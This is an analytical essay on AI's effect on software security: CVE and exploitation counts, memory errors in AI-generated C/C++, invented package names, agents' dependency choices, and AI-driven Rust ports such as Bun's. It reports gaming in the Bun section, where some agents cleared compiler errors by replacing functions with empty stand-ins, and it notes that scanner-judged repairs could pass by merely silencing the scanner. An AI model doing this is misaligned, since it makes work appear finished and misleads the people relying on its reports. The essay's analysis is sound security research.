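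Each CVE covers one mistake, however many programs contain it, so the overflow in libwebp counts as one flaw, or as two or three if its duplicate entries are included. Malicious packages are counted by registry name, even when many come from the same theft, so a single operation, ChainDrop, added 444 packages.

The chance of harm differs too. Of a thousand CVEs, attackers use about eight, judging by CISA's catalogue, or perhaps 20 to 30 if VulnCheck's larger count is nearer the truth. Of a thousand malicious packages, nearly all will do whatever they were written to do if somebody runs them, but most have next to no users. The expected harm from either is a product:

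$$H = n \times q \times v \times d$$

Here $n$ is the number of CVEs or packages, $q$ is the chance that attackers use the flaw or that anyone runs the package, $v$ is the number of victims each time and $d$ is the damage to each victim. The published counts give only $n$. For packages, $v$ varies especially widely, since one package can have no installations and another, like keyv, a huge number.

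### How AI inflates the number of CVEs

AI makes $n$ a worse guide than it was. Suppose a program contains 100 undiscovered flaws, and attackers would find and use five of them over the next year if nobody fixed any. Developers find 10 flaws a year without AI and 60 with it. The program's CVE count rises sixfold, but the expected number of flaws that attackers use falls from 4.5 to 2. The program is safer, provided that its users install the fixes and the attackers don't have the same AI.

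CVE counts have risen. Epoch AI tracks serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* (2026) puts Epoch AI's total for June 2026 at about 1,500, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. Epoch AI (2026) later revised that record from about 440 to about 490, which would make June's total about three times the record. The rise began in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws. Mozilla has credited it with 271 findings in one Firefox release. Epoch AI also thinks that part of the increase comes from more people looking for bugs.

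Across all software the increase is smaller. Trend Micro (2026) reports nearly 50% more CVEs in the first half of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, while the share rated critical has roughly halved. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* examined the 100 organisations that publish the most CVEs and found a measurable recent acceleration at only 24. The overall growth rate had already increased in October 2022, before AI could have contributed much.

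Empirical Security explains that the count partly measures how many people are available to check, argue over and publish each CVE. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) makes the same point about dips in the count, which often mean that staff were on holiday. Gale's figures from the CISA review also call for caution. They show CVEs more than doubling between fiscal 2024 and 2025, from 14,234 to 30,517, while Aviatrix's calendar-year figures show the total growing by only 23%. CISA was presumably working from a subset that grew for separate reasons.

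The number of flaws that attackers use has gone up, though it should have stayed flat or fallen if AI were only helping defenders to find old flaws. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws by 27 November 2026, against 224 in the same part of 2025. The totals to the end of July were close, at 172 in 2026 and 152 in 2025, but from August onwards CISA added 152, against 72 the year before.

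Exploited flaws have therefore grown about as fast as CVEs. In 2025 CISA added about 5.1 flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities for every thousand CVEs published. At its pace so far it would add about 357 in 2026, or 5.4 per thousand of the 66,000 CVEs that FIRST, an incident-response association, forecasts for the year. These ratios are rough because many additions are older CVEs. On this evidence, the rise in CVEs is not just a rise in harmless flaws. A likely reason is that attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw, and 71% of this year's additions have a 2026 CVE number.

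The count calls for caution because CISA may simply be confirming cases faster, which would raise it without any change in what attackers do. The number of additions linked to ransomware also hardly changed, going from 29 to 28. But Aviatrix warns that CISA often adds the ransomware mark late, so this year's figure will probably rise.

### Phones, servers and developers' machines

The counts support firmer conclusions about particular kinds of system than about software as a whole.

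On phones and in browsers, memory errors are clearly the larger problem. Charrier and colleagues name use-after-free as a leading way into browsers and operating-system kernels. Phone operating systems accounted for 15 of the 90 zero-days in 2025, and browsers for less than 10%, a historical low. Google takes this low share as a sign that hardening is working, but it also thinks attackers have become better at hiding. A malicious package can reach a phone only through an app whose developer has included it, and none of the counts above shows this happening often.

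On company servers and web applications, the larger problem is ordinary flaws in exposed software. Companies' software and equipment accounted for 43 of the 90 zero-days. About half of those 43 were in security and networking products, where Google commonly found missing input checks and incomplete authorisation. DomainTools notes that 42% of the exploited vulnerabilities in Verizon's 2025 edition affected web applications. Memory errors still matter because the devices that protect company networks often run C code and are exposed to the internet. But a company that writes its own software only in Java or Python would learn little about its risks from either the 70% figures or the package counts.

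On developers' computers and build servers, package attacks are very probably the larger problem, but the evidence is a list of incidents, which doesn't show how often they occur. CISA and Google count exploited flaws, and neither count includes installations of a compromised package, such as the compromised version of keyv. StepSecurity's search for ChainDrop's victims is one of the few attempts to measure how many builds a package attack reached, and it covered only a small sample.

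Settling the dispute would require counting, each year and in the same sample, how many organisations are breached through memory errors and how many through malicious packages, and recording the damage. Verizon is well placed to do this because it already collects cases from many contributors. It would have to record the type of flaw in each exploitation case, separate malicious packages from other third-party involvement, and trace stolen credentials back to where the thief got them. If 10% of breaches began with memory errors and 5% with malicious packages, about 500 well-investigated cases would be enough to show the difference. Tracing the credentials would be hardest, since the theft may have happened months earlier on a machine that nobody kept logs for.

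## What code written by AI does to both rates

The figures so far describe software written mostly by people, but the share written by AI is growing fast. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) cites a statement by Google that agents generate 75% of its new code. Future figures will depend on how many memory errors AI systems make per line of C or C++, how much C and C++ they write, and which packages they add.

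### Memory errors in generated code

The most alarming figures for C come from Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*. They gave seven models 500 programming requests, 100 in each of five areas where mistakes are dangerous, and ran the 3,500 answers through a detector made by their own company, Cobalt AI. On average, 67% of the answers to memory-allocation requests contained a flaw, as did 87% of the answers on integer arithmetic. All seven models wrote lines like this one:

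```c
int *numbers = malloc(n * sizeof(int));   /* ask for room for n numbers */
```

Each number takes four bytes, so the program multiplies `n` by four. In 32-bit arithmetic the largest possible result is 4,294,967,295, and anything above that wraps around, starting again from zero. If an attacker sets `n` to 1,073,741,825, the true product is 4,294,967,300, which wraps around to 4. The program allocates room for one number and then writes more than a billion. A safe version first rejects any `n` large enough to make the product wrap around.

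The detector looks for such suspicious lines, turns them into formulas and passes them to Z3, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. If Z3 finds a value of `n` that wraps around, that value triggers the flaw. Z3 confirmed 1,055 findings this way, while the detector flagged about 1,950 answers. The 67% and 87% therefore include findings based only on how the code looks.

The proofs also assume 32-bit arithmetic. Today's phones and servers mostly do this multiplication in 64 bits, where the product above fits easily, so the program either gets the full amount of memory or the allocation fails. The line is still dangerous on small 32-bit chips, or if `n` is a 64-bit number from outside the program. In a smaller trial, six widely used code checkers together missed 97.8% of the proven flaws. Blain and Noiseux treat this as a failing of the checkers, but the checkers may have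 been right not to flag some of them. An integer overflow becomes a memory error only if the program uses the wrong number as a size or a position, so the 87% isn't a rate of memory errors.

The 67% can't be compared directly with Android's densities. The requests resemble ones a developer might make, such as for a C function that reads `n` integers from a file into newly allocated memory, but each one requires a dangerous operation and there is no surrounding project. Converting the 67% into a density requires knowing how often such operations occur. If there were one every 100 lines, the 67% would mean 6,700 flaws per million lines. If there were one every 10,000 lines, it would mean 67.

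Blain and Noiseux also left out the strongest models of the time, partly because of cost, and used much weaker ones, including GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

*Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, May 2026) compared seven models on 81 requests and found similarly high rates, with at least one flaw in 73% to 90% of answers, depending on the model. These figures don't bear on memory errors, because all the answers were in Python, which is memory-safe. The models were also old ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3. About a quarter of the 995 flaws came from leaving a web framework's debug mode switched on.

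Morkonda and colleagues took their requests from a collection designed to lead models towards particular weaknesses. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, gave 26 requests from the same collection to newer models. Two code scanners found no flaws in 54% of the first drafts by Claude Opus 4.8, against 31% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. When Surikov gave the models the scanners' findings and a second model's review and asked for repairs, the number of flagged flaws fell by 29% to 69%, but 15% to 22% of the repairs introduced a new kind of flaw. The same scanners supplied the findings and assessed the repairs, so a repair that stopped a scanner from flagging a flaw without fixing it would have counted as a success.

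These studies don't show whether people would have done better. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) compared C++ programs by three open-weight models with human solutions to the same programming-contest problems. The researchers ran the programs with sanitizers, tools that report illegal memory accesses and arithmetic overflows. The sanitizers reported errors in 9.3% of the AI programs and 2.6% of the human ones. After adjusting for the length of the code and the share of tests it passed, the odds of an error were still about twice as high for the AI programs. Overflows of allocated memory were about ten times as frequent in the AI programs, though out-of-bounds reads were more frequent in the human ones.

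A different kind of checker, which explores every path through a program up to a limit, gave the opposite result. Among the 40% of programs it could reach a verdict on, it found violations more often in human code after Mahmud and colleagues made a similar adjustment. The human programs had an advantage because the contest had already accepted them, while the models had one attempt and no chance to test. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) reports that checkers that only read the code found fewer buffer errors in AI-written C than in human C, but the AI-written C was not safer overall.

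Whether AI makes more or fewer errors than people depends on the tool, and Mahmud and colleagues make no claim about the leading models. For now, it seems best to assume that AI makes about as many memory errors per line of C and C++ as people do, and to check how much the conclusions change if the true rate is half or double that.

### Agents in existing C and C++ projects

Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich ran a test much closer to real work, using agents that can explore a project, edit files and run commands. They picked 20 places in five widely used C and C++ projects where someone had once found a memory error, removed the code there, and asked the agent to write the missing code from a short description. In one version of each task, similar code elsewhere in the project was safe, and in the other it contained the same kind of mistake. They then ran the input that had triggered the original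 error.

All five agents wrote much less secure code when the similar code was faulty. The share of working solutions without the error was 35.4 percentage points lower on average, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it fell from 91% to 42%. The group also included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which were new in autumn 2026, so newer models have this weakness too.

When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to review their own faulty code, the agents identified the specific error in about 70% of cases. When asked to explain their choice, they answered in about 76% of cases that they had followed other code in the project. They rarely warned of a possible flaw without being asked. Opus 5.5 did so at the end of 12% of its faulty solutions, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Telling the agents to be careful or to follow good security practice narrowed the gap but did not close it, and telling them to match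 the project's style widened it.

A review step is an obvious remedy. If agents fixed every fault they recognised, about 30% of the faulty solutions would remain. Sun and colleagues requested reviews only of code they knew to be faulty, so their experiment didn't measure how often agents would "fix" code that was fine. Blain and Noiseux found much the same pattern with older models, which recognised 79% of their own proven flaws on review.

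These percentages aren't general error rates either. Sun and colleagues set every task at a place where a programmer had once made a mistake, and they chose only places with similar code nearby. But they tested each solution with only one known input, so the percentages would leave out any other memory errors.

The result complicates Google's argument about old code. In the decay formula, the vulnerability density of new code, $D_0$, doesn't depend on the surrounding code. If agents copy the mistakes they find, then $D_0$ depends on how many old errors remain, and a neglected C++ project will get worse new code than a well-kept one. Fixing old errors would then also make new code safer. An agent working in safe Rust can't copy a memory error because the compiler would reject it, but it can copy other mistakes. In a second experiment, with web services in Python, Go, JavaScript and Rust, faulty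 neighbouring programs lowered the share of correct and secure solutions by 3.4 points, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4.

### How much code, and in which language

Even if AI made no more errors per line than people, the total could rise because there would be more code. Suppose a team writes one million new lines a year, half in C++ and half in Rust. At the densities Vander Stoep gives for Android, about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of C and C++ and 0.2 for Rust, the team adds about 500 a year, nearly all in the C++. If AI tripled the team's output and the C++ share fell to a tenth, the team would add about 300 a year. If the C++ share fell only to a quarter, the team would add about 750, more than before, even though three-quarters of the new code would be Rust.

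The total falls only if the new C++ share $s$ satisfies

$$s < \frac{s_0}{k\,r}$$

where $s_0$ is the old share, $k$ is the growth in the amount of code, and $r$ is the number of errors per line of C++ compared with before. With $s_0$ at 50%, $k$ at 3 and no change in quality, the limit is about 17%.

| Growth in code | Limit if C++ errors per line halve | Limit if they stay the same | Limit if they double |
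|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 50% | 25% |
| 3 times | 33% | 17% | 8% |
| 10 times | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |

The limit hardly depends on Android's vulnerability densities, which are doubtful. With the cautious figures from earlier, 100 vulnerabilities per million lines for C++ and 3.3 for Rust, tripling the code gives a limit of about 14% instead of 17%. In effect, if quality is unchanged, the team must not write more C++ than the 500,000 lines it wrote before.

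The tripling is an assumption. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) quotes an estimate that AI wrote 29% to 30% of the Python functions by US contributors on GitHub at the end of 2024, and that adopting AI was associated with only 3.6% more code contributions. To offset growth that small, the C++ share would only have to fall from 50% to 48%. But that estimate predates agents that can work alone for hours, and the speed at which agents wrote Amazon's emulator suggests that much larger increases are now possible, at least for new projects.

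*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) used a collection of 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes) that coding agents made to public GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. About 80% of the pull requests were in JavaScript or TypeScript, Python, Go, or C#, which are all memory-safe. Rust came fifth by number of projects, so C and C++ each appeared in fewer projects than Rust.

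This is good news about the average, but it mostly reflects what kinds of software use agents. The 10,107 Go pull requests, for example, came from 242 projects, so a few busy projects can shape the result. An agent asked to change a browser or an operating-system kernel will usually write in the language that is already there, so more JavaScript elsewhere doesn't make Chromium safer. None of these studies reports the number that would settle the matter, which is how many new lines of C and C++ were written per year, before and after agents arrived, in the large projects that attackers care about.

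### Invented package names

Models also affect the supply chain, sometimes by recommending packages that don't exist. An attacker can find out which names a model tends to invent, register one on npm or PyPI, and wait for somebody to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

The standard measurement of how often models invent packages is in *We Have a Package for You!*, by Spracklen and colleagues, which tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. About 20% of the 2.23 million packages the models suggested didn't exist, and the invented ones had 205,474 different names. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones.

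*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gave the same requests to five models from late 2025 and early 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Invented names made up 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions. The open-weight model did no worse than the others, so the earlier 20% figure is out of date for good models. But the best 2026 model only matched the best one from 2024.

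The first versions of this study reported higher rates, partly because they counted correct code as mistakes. In Python, the name a program imports can differ from the name of the package that provides it, so correct code may import a name that matches no package. Churilov corrected this in November 2026 by checking each name against the live registries.

Churilov also accidentally published a list of invented package names, which allowed a test of whether attackers use such lists. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names, or roughly 1%, and names on the public list were registered at no higher a rate than the rest. One of the 25 is known to have carried malware. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of 22 others, and researchers may have registered some of those to keep attackers from using the names.

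Combined, these rates are low. Out of 100,000 package mentions, a model would invent about 4,000, and if one invented name in 2,282 leads to malware after six months, fewer than two of the 100,000 mentions would. The estimate assumes that attackers don't favour the most frequently invented names, but attentive attackers surely would. All five models invented the same 104 names, so one registration could catch users of several companies' models. At least 23 names that the models suggested had belonged to malware that the registries later removed.

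The method also misses some invented names, because it counts a name as invented only if nobody had registered it when the model suggested it. A name that an attacker had already registered looks like a correct answer. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small models that run on a developer's own computer, and about half of the names they invented already existed on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes. An unregistered name is largely harmless to an agent, because the installation fails and the agent tries something else, but a lookalike installs successfully and the agent carries on.

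Models invent GitHub accounts and web domains as well as packages. Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, sent four models about 439,000 requests based on questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. Of the GitHub accounts the models referred to, 6% to 18% didn't exist, and neither did 2% to 3% of the web domains. One model referred to an expired domain that had belonged to a real JavaScript package and was for sale.

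The models did worst on plugins for automated builds, where 70% to 96% of the plugins they suggested didn't exist. Attackers could have registered 15% to 35% of the accounts behind them. A malicious build plugin is especially dangerous because it runs on the machine that publishes the software, often with the credentials to publish it. But the models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and two small versions of Llama 3.1, which are now very old, and current agents can look a plugin up before using it.

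Models also invented packages much more often when Li and Gao explicitly asked for one. GPT-4o-mini invented 8% of the Python packages it named when answering an ordinary question and 37% when told to name one. Models of that generation seem to have tended to make up an answer rather than give none.

The worms of 2026 all spread through real packages that people already used, and none of the year's large attacks relied on invented names. Slopsquatting has so far added little to supply-chain risk.

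### Old versions and unrequested packages

A model learns from code written before its training ended, so it tends to suggest old versions of packages. Li and Gao found known vulnerabilities in 5% to 7% of the third-party web component versions recommended by the models they tested. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash three times on each of 60 tasks they wrote around the most downloaded packages in six ecosystems. In runs where the agent declared the package, Opus specified an out-of-date version 29% of the time and DeepSeek 39%.

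Most of Opus's misses came from GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, where both agents wrote an old version number from memory in all 30 runs. Without those runs, the miss rates are about 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. The agents did well on npm and PyPI because the usual installation commands fetch the newest version automatically. Mistakes happen when an agent writes a version number into a file instead of running a command.

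An old version of a dependency isn't necessarily vulnerable. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) checked real pull requests from the collection that Twist and Zhang used. When agents added or updated a dependency, they chose a version with a known vulnerability 2.5% of the time, compared with 1.6% for people. A fixed version was already available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. The agents introduced 924 vulnerable versions and fixed 826, while people introduced 659 and fixed 1,975. The agents and people may have been doing different jobs, and some of the human pull requests may have been made only to apply security fixes.

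Sharma and colleagues propose a remedy that illustrates the conflict between the two kinds of dependency risk. Their tool blocks any version except the latest, which protects against accidental flaws that the newest release has fixed. But during the 100 minutes when the newest release of keyv was malicious, the tool would have directed agents to install it.

The agents in these tests also chose packages without being asked. The tasks described a feature and never mentioned a dependency, but Opus added one in 146 of 180 runs. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, describe the same behaviour in Anthropic's coding agent. If a developer tells it to add a database, it picks the product, installs the packages, writes the code that connects them and commits the result. The developer may approve all of this without considering whose code has just run on their computer.

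Whether agents add more packages than people do is harder to say, because two studies of the same collection disagree. Twist and Zhang found that only 1.3% of agents' pull requests added a dependency, 2,128 new dependencies in total. The percentages in Singla and colleagues imply about 24,000, a tenfold difference that their wider range of languages can't explain. Twist and Zhang's method probably missed many, since it found a new dependency in just nine of 7,480 JavaScript and TypeScript pull requests, although 38% of the 7,480 imported outside packages. Singla and colleagues may have overcounted by counting a package again for every part of a project that lists it.

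If the larger count is roughly right, agents added about 8,300 more dependencies than they removed, or one for every four pull requests. For people, the figure is almost one per pull request. Agents would then add fewer net dependencies per pull request than people but, as with errors in the C++ calculation, would still increase a project's total faster if they made more than four times as many changes.

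### Writing a function instead of importing a package

AI could also reduce the number of dependencies. Many packages exist because writing, testing and maintaining a small function used to take longer than installing somebody else's. Paulund's *Small npm Packages Are Mostly Dead* (2026) describes a developer who has stopped installing most small packages because AI writes the same functions in seconds and fits them to the project. Developers would no longer need to install packages like left-pad, a tiny package whose withdrawal in 2016 broke thousands of others.

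The experiments by Sharma and colleagues give this some incidental support. Opus 5.5 added no dependency in 34 of its 180 runs, and 21 of those were among the 30 npm runs. It therefore did without any package in 70% of the tasks built around npm's most popular ones. DeepSeek behaved similarly. In Java it always added a dependency. The npm tasks were probably easier to solve without a package, since many of npm's most downloaded packages are small utilities. The experiments included no human comparison, but few JavaScript programmers would have written so much themselves a few years ago.

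The effect on a program's total risk may be small, because most packages are brought in by other packages. Debug and chalk are in so many programs for this reason, and an agent that writes its own version for one application doesn't remove them from the rest of the dependency tree. In the earlier example, a program with 1,000 dependencies had a 9.5% chance per year of at least one compromise. Replacing 20 small packages that have no dependencies of their own lowers that to 9.3%. Replacing one framework that brings in 200 packages lowers it to 7.7%, but few people would want an agent to rewrite a framework. The benefit would be much larger if the maintainers of popular packages replaced their own dependencies, since each package they dropped would also be removed from every program downstream.

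Home-made code has its own drawbacks. Spatie's *The robots are replacing the packages* recommends keeping packages for hard problems and for connections to outside services, where somebody has to keep up with changes. Spatie makes packages, so it has an interest in this advice, but the point is sound for security too. When someone finds a flaw in a package, its users get a corrected version and a scanner can detect that they need it. Nobody issues a warning about a function that an agent wrote for one company. Agents also tend to write the same code repeatedly, so a flaw corrected in one copy can survive in the others. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), agents reused their own earlier code in only 67% to 86% of the cases where they should have, even though they had nearly always read it.

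These drawbacks hardly matter for a function that pads a piece of text, so removing the package is a clear gain. But they probably outweigh the small chance that someone hijacks the package if the function decodes images or checks passwords. A replacement written in C or C++ can also introduce a memory error while removing the supply-chain risk.

No published measurement seems to show dependency counts falling. The number of open-source components in the average application that Black Duck audits rose by about 30% in one year, when AI coding tools were already widely used. The audits don't separate projects that use agents from those that don't, so the rise can't be attributed to AI. If agents are replacing small packages, the effect is not yet large enough to show in the totals.

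## Whether AI can move existing C and C++ code to safe languages

Even if agents wrote all new code in Rust from tomorrow, the existing C and C++ would stay in use. The decay argument suggests leaving most of it alone, because people keep finding and fixing its errors. That argument is weaker for a library that opens untrusted files and that nobody checks for errors. Agents working in old C and C++ projects also tend to copy the mistakes around them. The blogger kirancodes, in *Humanity is stained by the sins of C*, accepts that Rust has won for new code but thinks no language model can get rid of the old C by rewriting it. Several teams tried in 2026, with better results than kirancodes's view would predict.

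### What C code leaves out

A C program might declare a function like this:

```c
char *get_name(struct user *u);
```

The function returns a pointer to some text. The declaration doesn't record how long the text is, or whether the caller has to free it. If the caller frees text that the user record still needs, the result is a use-after-free. If each side expects the other to free it, the program leaks memory. C programmers keep the answer in a comment or in their heads, but a Rust declaration has to include it:

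```rust
fn get_name(u: &User) -> String   // the caller now owns the text
fn get_name(u: &User) -> &str     // the user record still owns it
```

To choose between these, a translator has to trace how the rest of the program uses the text, which may involve dozens of files.

A tool can convert C to Rust without working out which part of the program owns each piece of memory, by turning every C pointer into a Rust raw pointer inside unsafe code. The existing converter c2rust works this way, according to *CRISP & CLEAR*, a project page from the research company Galois. The result compiles and behaves as before, memory errors included, so the conversion achieves very little until someone works out the ownership.

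Translated code also usually has to call untranslated C libraries. Those calls need unsafe blocks, and the Rust compiler can't check what a C library does with a pointer.

Skilled programmers can move C code to a safe language by hand. *Porting C to Rust for a Fast and Safe AV1 Media Decoder* (Crane, 2024) describes how a team did this for a video decoder. The question is whether AI can make such work cheap enough to do routinely.

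### The Bun rewrite

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside the browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its developers wrote most of it in Zig, which, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) lists some of the bugs the team fixed in a single release, including several use-after-frees, an out-of-bounds write and a double free (freeing the same block twice). Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes the model that did the rewriting. He therefore has an interest in the result, although he is open about what went wrong.

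Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to port it by hand, working on nothing else. Instead, he ran up to 64 copies of a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for 11 days in May 2026. This cost about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig.

Sumner and the model first spent about three hours writing rules for translating each Zig pattern into Rust. Agents then examined every field of every data structure, traced how the program used it, and recorded how long its memory had to last, information the Zig code lacked. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448. One agent wrote each piece, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections.

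At first the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents used as a to-do list. Some agents cleared errors by replacing functions with empty stand-ins, until Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions. The agents then worked through Bun's own tests, which are in TypeScript and so could run against either version. Sumner merged the new code on 14 May, once the full suite passed on all six platforms. On Linux, the suite ran 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million checks.

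The reviewing agents caught errors that the compiler had accepted. For example, on Windows, Bun calls a C library, libuv, to close a pipe, which is a channel between two programs. libuv keeps the pointer, closes the pipe a moment later, and then calls a Bun function that frees the memory. The new Rust code held the pipe in a `Box`, a type that frees its memory automatically when the code holding it finishes. Rust would have freed the memory before libuv finished using it, and the Bun function would then have freed it a second time. The fix stops Rust from freeing the box automatically. The reviewing agent saw only the changed lines and had been told to assume they were wrong.

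Automatic cleanup prevents this kind of error inside safe Rust, but here it caused one because the C library was also managing the memory.

Sumner counts 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked before the port and broke after it, and the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. One of them, in simplified form, looked like this:

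```text
assert(graph.insertStale(file) == expected);           Zig
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file) == expected);   Rust
```

Both lines add a file to a list and check the result. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program always adds the file. Rust removes `debug_assert!` from the release version of a program, along with any code inside the parentheses. The released program therefore never added the file, and for some React developers, pages stopped refreshing properly when they edited their code. Developers who tested the debug version saw nothing wrong.

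Another regression shows a benefit of moving to Rust. Bun's Zig code contained an off-by-one error that could write past the end of a list, and its old macOS and Linux builds ran without bounds checks. The agents copied the error into the Rust code, and a placeholder number they had left there made it reachable in large projects. Rust stopped the program instead of letting it write past the end of the list, as the old builds would have.

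### Objections to the new Bun

The most common criticism concerns unsafe code. About 4% of Bun's Rust, some 27,000 of 780,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. Android's share is about the same, but Android's engineers wrote and reviewed theirs over several years, while most of Bun's came from a mechanical port. Sumner replies that 78% of the blocks are a single line, typically a pointer from C++ or a call into a C library, and that he expects the share of unsafe code to fall as the team cleans up the code.

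Zig has no equivalent of the unsafe marker, so anyone looking for memory errors in the old Bun had to consider all 535,496 lines. They can now start with the 27,000 lines in unsafe blocks. At 100 memory errors per million lines, the low estimate used earlier for C and C++, the old code would have about 54 errors and the unsafe blocks about 3. This comparison slightly overstates the port's benefit, because a mistake in the safe code around an unsafe block can also cause a memory error. The port also covered only the Zig code. About a fifth of Bun's own code was C++, and Bun includes several large C and C++ libraries, such as the JavaScript engine from Apple's Safari browser.

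Soon after the merge, programmers found undefined behaviour in the new code. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) reports flaws of this kind in Rust's own standard library, so a port this large was likely to have some too. Bun's team now runs Miri, a tool that executes Rust code and reports undefined behaviour, on a growing part of the codebase. The code has also been through 11 rounds of AI security review, and fuzzers have run Bun's parsers 100 billion times, leading to around 15 proposed fixes.

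Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, had doubts about the tests. Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted any, and that he checked by hand that they were running. But 19 regressions got past them, so passing the suite didn't prove that the two versions behaved identically. Tests can also miss a use-after-free, because the sanitizer that Bun's team runs them with can report one only if a test triggers it.

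The port still looks like an improvement. The new version fixes 128 bugs that can be reproduced in the old one, and in a test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB. Anthropic's Claude Code has run on the new version since June, and few users noticed the change. There is no count yet of memory-safety vulnerabilities before and after the port, and collecting one will take a year or so.

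### How much work people still do

Google's rewrite of giflib, a library that reads GIF images, was much smaller, at about 3,000 lines of C, and people were more closely involved in the code itself. According to the project's site, GIFLIB, the code dates to 1989 and is used in browsers, game consoles, smartphones and probably cash machines. Google did the rewrite to reduce memory-safety vulnerabilities, according to its *Scaling Memory Safety*. *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞*, by the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), describes the steps.

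Google's engineers gave the C code to Gemini and asked for Rust that kept the original function names, so that existing C programs could call the new library without changes. The first version needed manual corrections. Gemini had trouble determining which code owned each pointer and how long the memory behind it had to last, especially where Rust and C met. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) concludes that AI translations need continuing human oversight.

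The engineers then decoded more than 30 million real GIFs with both versions and checked that the pictures matched exactly. They also spent six days on differential fuzzing, feeding both versions the same generated inputs and comparing what they did over 200 million runs. This exposed two faults in the original C. One was a mishandled special case in the decompression code, and the other was an out-of-bounds write that an earlier patch had introduced.

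Outside researchers later reported the out-of-bounds write, which became CVE-2026-26740. Google's servers were unaffected because they already ran the Rust version, so the translation had removed the flaw there before the public knew about it. NVD's *CVE-2026-26740* lists denial of service as the consequence, so the flaw was probably less serious than the WebP vulnerability.

The Rust library is about as fast as the C one, and Google was confident enough in it to remove the sandbox around image decoding, which shortened the longest delays. Removing the sandbox gives up some protection, because a Rust library that C programs can call needs unsafe code at the boundary, and the sandbox would have limited the damage from a mistake there. A few people can thoroughly check the boundary in 3,000 lines of code, but removing the sandbox would be harder to defend for a library the size of Bun.

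*Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andreas Kling, lead developer of the new web browser Ladybird, on porting parts of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. Kling used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, steering them with hundreds of small prompts, and decided himself what to port and what the Rust should look like. The port produced about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks. Kling estimates that it would have taken him several months by hand.

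The ported parts translate JavaScript into simpler instructions that another part of the engine carries out. Kling required the Rust version's instructions to match the C++ version's byte for byte, and reports no regressions. This check is stricter than Bun's because it can reveal differences in the instructions that never affect a test's final result. But the ported parts are the easy ones, because they are fairly self-contained, have an extensive public test suite, and don't share memory with running JavaScript code. Sumner says such sharing caused many of Bun's memory problems.

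DARPA's TRACTOR programme has a harder goal than any of these projects, which is to automate the translation. Galois and three partners, including Immunant, are developing two tools for it, CRISP and CLEAR. According to their project page, relying on AI alone leads to compiler errors and invented code, and some programs are too long for the model to process. That was a fair description of earlier models, but Bun's agents got through 16,000 compiler errors in a day or so and handled the program's length by working file by file. Commercial projects are ahead of TRACTOR for code that has good tests and an expert to supervise, but TRACTOR's research still matters for the large amount of old C that has neither.

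### Tests, differential fuzzing and proof

Users of a translated program need to know whether it is memory-safe and whether it behaves like the original. The compiler enforces memory safety in safe Rust regardless of how good the tests are, so weak tests mainly risk missing ordinary bugs. In unsafe Rust, both memory safety and matching behavior depend on other checks.

Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. Differential fuzzing covers far more, because nobody has to write down the right answers when the old program supplies them. It also gives a rough measure of confidence. If none of $n$ randomly chosen inputs shows a difference, the true rate of differences is very probably below

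$$\frac{3}{n}$$

For 30 million GIFs, that is one file in ten million, if the files people open in future resemble the ones Google collected. An attacker's file won't resemble them. Years of fuzzing missed the WebP flaw, and a difference between two versions of a library could be just as hard to find.

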